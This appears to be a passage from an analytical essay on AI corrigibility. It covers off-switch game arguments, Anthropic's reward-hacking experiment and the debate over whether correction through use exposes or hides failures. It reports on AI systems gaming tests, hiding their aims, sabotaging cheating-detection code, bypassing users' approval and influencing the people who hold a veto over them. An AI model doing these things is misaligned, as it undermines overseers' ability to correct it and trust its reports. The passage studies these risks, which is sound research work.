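Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts the proof but doubts that real machines would meet its assumptions, including the assumption that the machine values information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Developers might want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine may prefer not to learn something because the evidence could be misleading. Exact updating also takes so much computation in complex problems that machines will at best approximate it, so a well-informed machine should not be certain that it will update correctly.

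Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. By its estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, because her veto avoids an average loss of 5 in one case out of ten. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than the value of booking at once when e exceeds about 1.2%.

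In the earlier table, a robot that was 90% confident could tolerate a human error rate of 10%. Here the limit is about 1.2%, because the good outcomes are much larger than the bad ones, so wrongly blocking a good booking is far worse than wrongly allowing a bad one. An assistant that expects large benefits from its plans will therefore be quick to dismiss objections. People do give misleading answers, because they mishear, change their minds, or say what they think others want to hear.

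Booking the hotel may be right in this case, and Neth agrees that the choice is rational from the assistant's point of view. But the choice is only as good as the assistant's starting beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was meant to spare developers from having to specify what people want. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about what people want, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard. Letting the assistant listen to Alice before it decides doesn't solve the problem either, because with an error rate of 2% it would still book the hotel after hearing her say no.

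A guarantee can fail when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't, even if the human makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

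Suppose running code that matches the system is worth 3, running old code on the new system is worth -1, and running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth -5. If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she can infer from the question that the code is new and answer correctly, and the average value rises to 1.25. A perfectly cooperative assistant would therefore bypass her half the time. If the assistant could show her which version the code was for, always asking would have the highest value, 1.5. People who want a system to defer to them should therefore make sure they can see what they are approving.

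A system could also keep the switch working but make sure nobody uses it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that is certain of its goal and its own competence. For such an agent, the possibility that people will override it has only a downside. A goal that includes human welfare would stop it from harming everyone, but not from influencing the few people who hold the veto. If ten people oversee a system that serves ten million, a goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives harm to those ten only a millionth of the total weight. Clark's argument is theoretical, and it is an open question whether any current system holds its goals this way. Clark agrees that an agent unsure of its goal could prefer to leave people's veto in place, under the conditions the off-switch literature sets out.

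### What training on a flawed score can teach

Developers do not build current language models as players of the off-switch game, and Neth notes that nothing in the models' design obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Experiments are therefore a better guide than proofs to how these models respond to correction.

In the most relevant study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones on which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and it hid its own aims while appearing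 to share its developers'. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

This matters for replacing a criterion because training on the flawed score also changed how the model behaved outside the tests. A company that found the cheating and fixed the tests might still have a model that damages the tools the company would use to find the next fault. The help desk's simple assistant could only close too many tickets, and a new measure would have fixed that. With a model like Anthropic's, going back to a copy from before the cheating began would be safer, much as Wolf and colleagues got their most robust results by restarting from the original model.

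After the researchers gave the model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating helped, as did making the safety training more varied and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. When told this, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct, apparently because the model had stopped associating it with breaking the rules.

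The researchers had told the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating was easy, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that this can happen with a developer's real tasks. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, arose without anyone planning it, but it is much harder to trace to a cause.

### The case for correcting failures through use

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release AI systems gradually and learn from what goes wrong, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company says that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it. Laboratory testers cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will try, and it is better to discover a fault in a weak system than in a powerful one.

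The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. A system has to prove itself on less important work first, and one that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail there. On this view, AI spreads through the economy slowly enough for people to notice problems and for companies, courts and regulators to respond.

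People have repeatedly withdrawn or changed systems that optimised an imperfect measure. OpenAI rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o within days, England dropped its exam algorithm four days after the results came out, and Facebook eventually stopped rewarding anger. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post by Grue_Slinky, describes an older example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer recommended. The first plan called for 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. He was able to reject each plan before following it, and the method remained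 very useful for other problems.

### The case that correction hides failures

Dantzig could tell at a glance that the diet was absurd. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes failures that are harder to see. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crime, but much less well for helping the voter decide wisely or preventing crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people achieve the two kinds of goal.

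Christiano accepts that people will correct the proxies for a while by noticing problems, improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complicated, that work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people will use trial and error for it as well. Correction then needs its own measure, such as the number of complaints or incidents, and that measure can fail like any other. Meanwhile people really will be getting richer, so they may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

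Correction could produce this result without anyone intending it. Suppose every new version of a system introduces 100 faults, of which people can see 80. The developers remove 90% of the visible faults before the next version and none of the hidden ones. After ten versions, about nine visible faults remain, along with 200 hidden ones. The number of faults the developers know about stays small and stable, even though the total grows with every version.

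Christiano adds a stronger version, in which some systems seek influence for its own sake. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for these systems to gain responsibility. If developers are good at eliminating small failures, they may get no warning from medium-sized failures before a large one.

CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and judge their officers, is a human example of the milder problem. Clarke reports that New York's recorded crime fell by 80% in one period, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Pressure to reduce the figure had led to widespread under-reporting. But the under-reporting came to light, and crime had still fallen a great deal, so both sides of the argument can cite the case.

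### How strong are the objections to Christiano?

One objection to the failures Christiano describes is that a system capable of them would probably also be capable of following a vague instruction such as "keep people safe", so its developers would have less need for a crude proxy. To hide its failures from the public for years, for example, a law-enforcement system would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and elections. Language models have made this objection stronger, since they follow vague instructions far better than earlier software did. But a system can understand an instruction without having been trained to carry it out. The cheating model in Anthropic's experiment presumably understood that it was supposed to write working code, and it had still learned to do whatever passed the tests.

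Another objection is that the pressure to optimise may be weaker than Christiano supposes. Large technology companies have plenty of spare money, regulators already watch banks and hospitals closely, and many public institutions resist change so strongly that excessive optimisation is hardly their main problem. The effects of millions of systems pursuing different measures may also partly cancel out. The objection seems right for much of the economy, but it is least convincing for AI development, where competition led Anthropic to give up an unconditional promise to pause.

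A more automated economy might also be easier to inspect, since computers can record far more than any official could. The help desk's records already contain every word the assistant has written. More of the same data would not have helped its managers, though, because nobody had recorded whether the customers' products worked.

The two arguments apply to different kinds of failure. Use is very good at exposing faults that annoy someone quickly, such as a bad answer or an unfair grade, but poor at exposing those that people enjoy, don't know about or can't trace to their cause. Doctors used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before independent researchers published a large test of it.

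### Observations that would favour each view

Developers could collect evidence on this disagreement without waiting for a disaster.

| What to measure | Result that would favour correction through use | Result that would favour Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a fault's appearance and its discovery | It gets shorter as systems improve | It gets longer, or people find more faults by accident |
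| Who discovers serious faults | Mostly the owner, before release | Mostly victims and outside researchers |
| Behaviour in settings that a repair didn't cover | It improves along with the settings that the repair did cover | It stays the same or gets worse |
| Audits that nobody uses for training or launch decisions | They improve in step with the official measures | They fall behind, by more each year |
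| What happens after a decision to stop | The system stops, and customers manage | The owner reverses the decision or can't carry it out |

The fourth row is the most useful because a company can plan it as an experiment. Suppose the help desk's staff list twenty ways the assistant might harm customers and choose ten at random. The engineers see results only for those ten and fix whatever faults they find. An outside team measures the other ten and keeps the results to itself for a year. If harms in the first group fall by half and harms in the second fall by nearly as much, the fixes are improving the assistant in general. If only the first group improves, the engineers are removing only the faults they can see.

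Existing evidence on the third row is mixed. Anthropic's standard safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations but barely changed its behaviour as an agent, as Christiano would expect. More varied training did carry over to its work as an agent, as the other side would expect. However, the researchers knew where to look for the remaining misconduct because they had caused it themselves, whereas a developer with an ordinary product would have to find it first.
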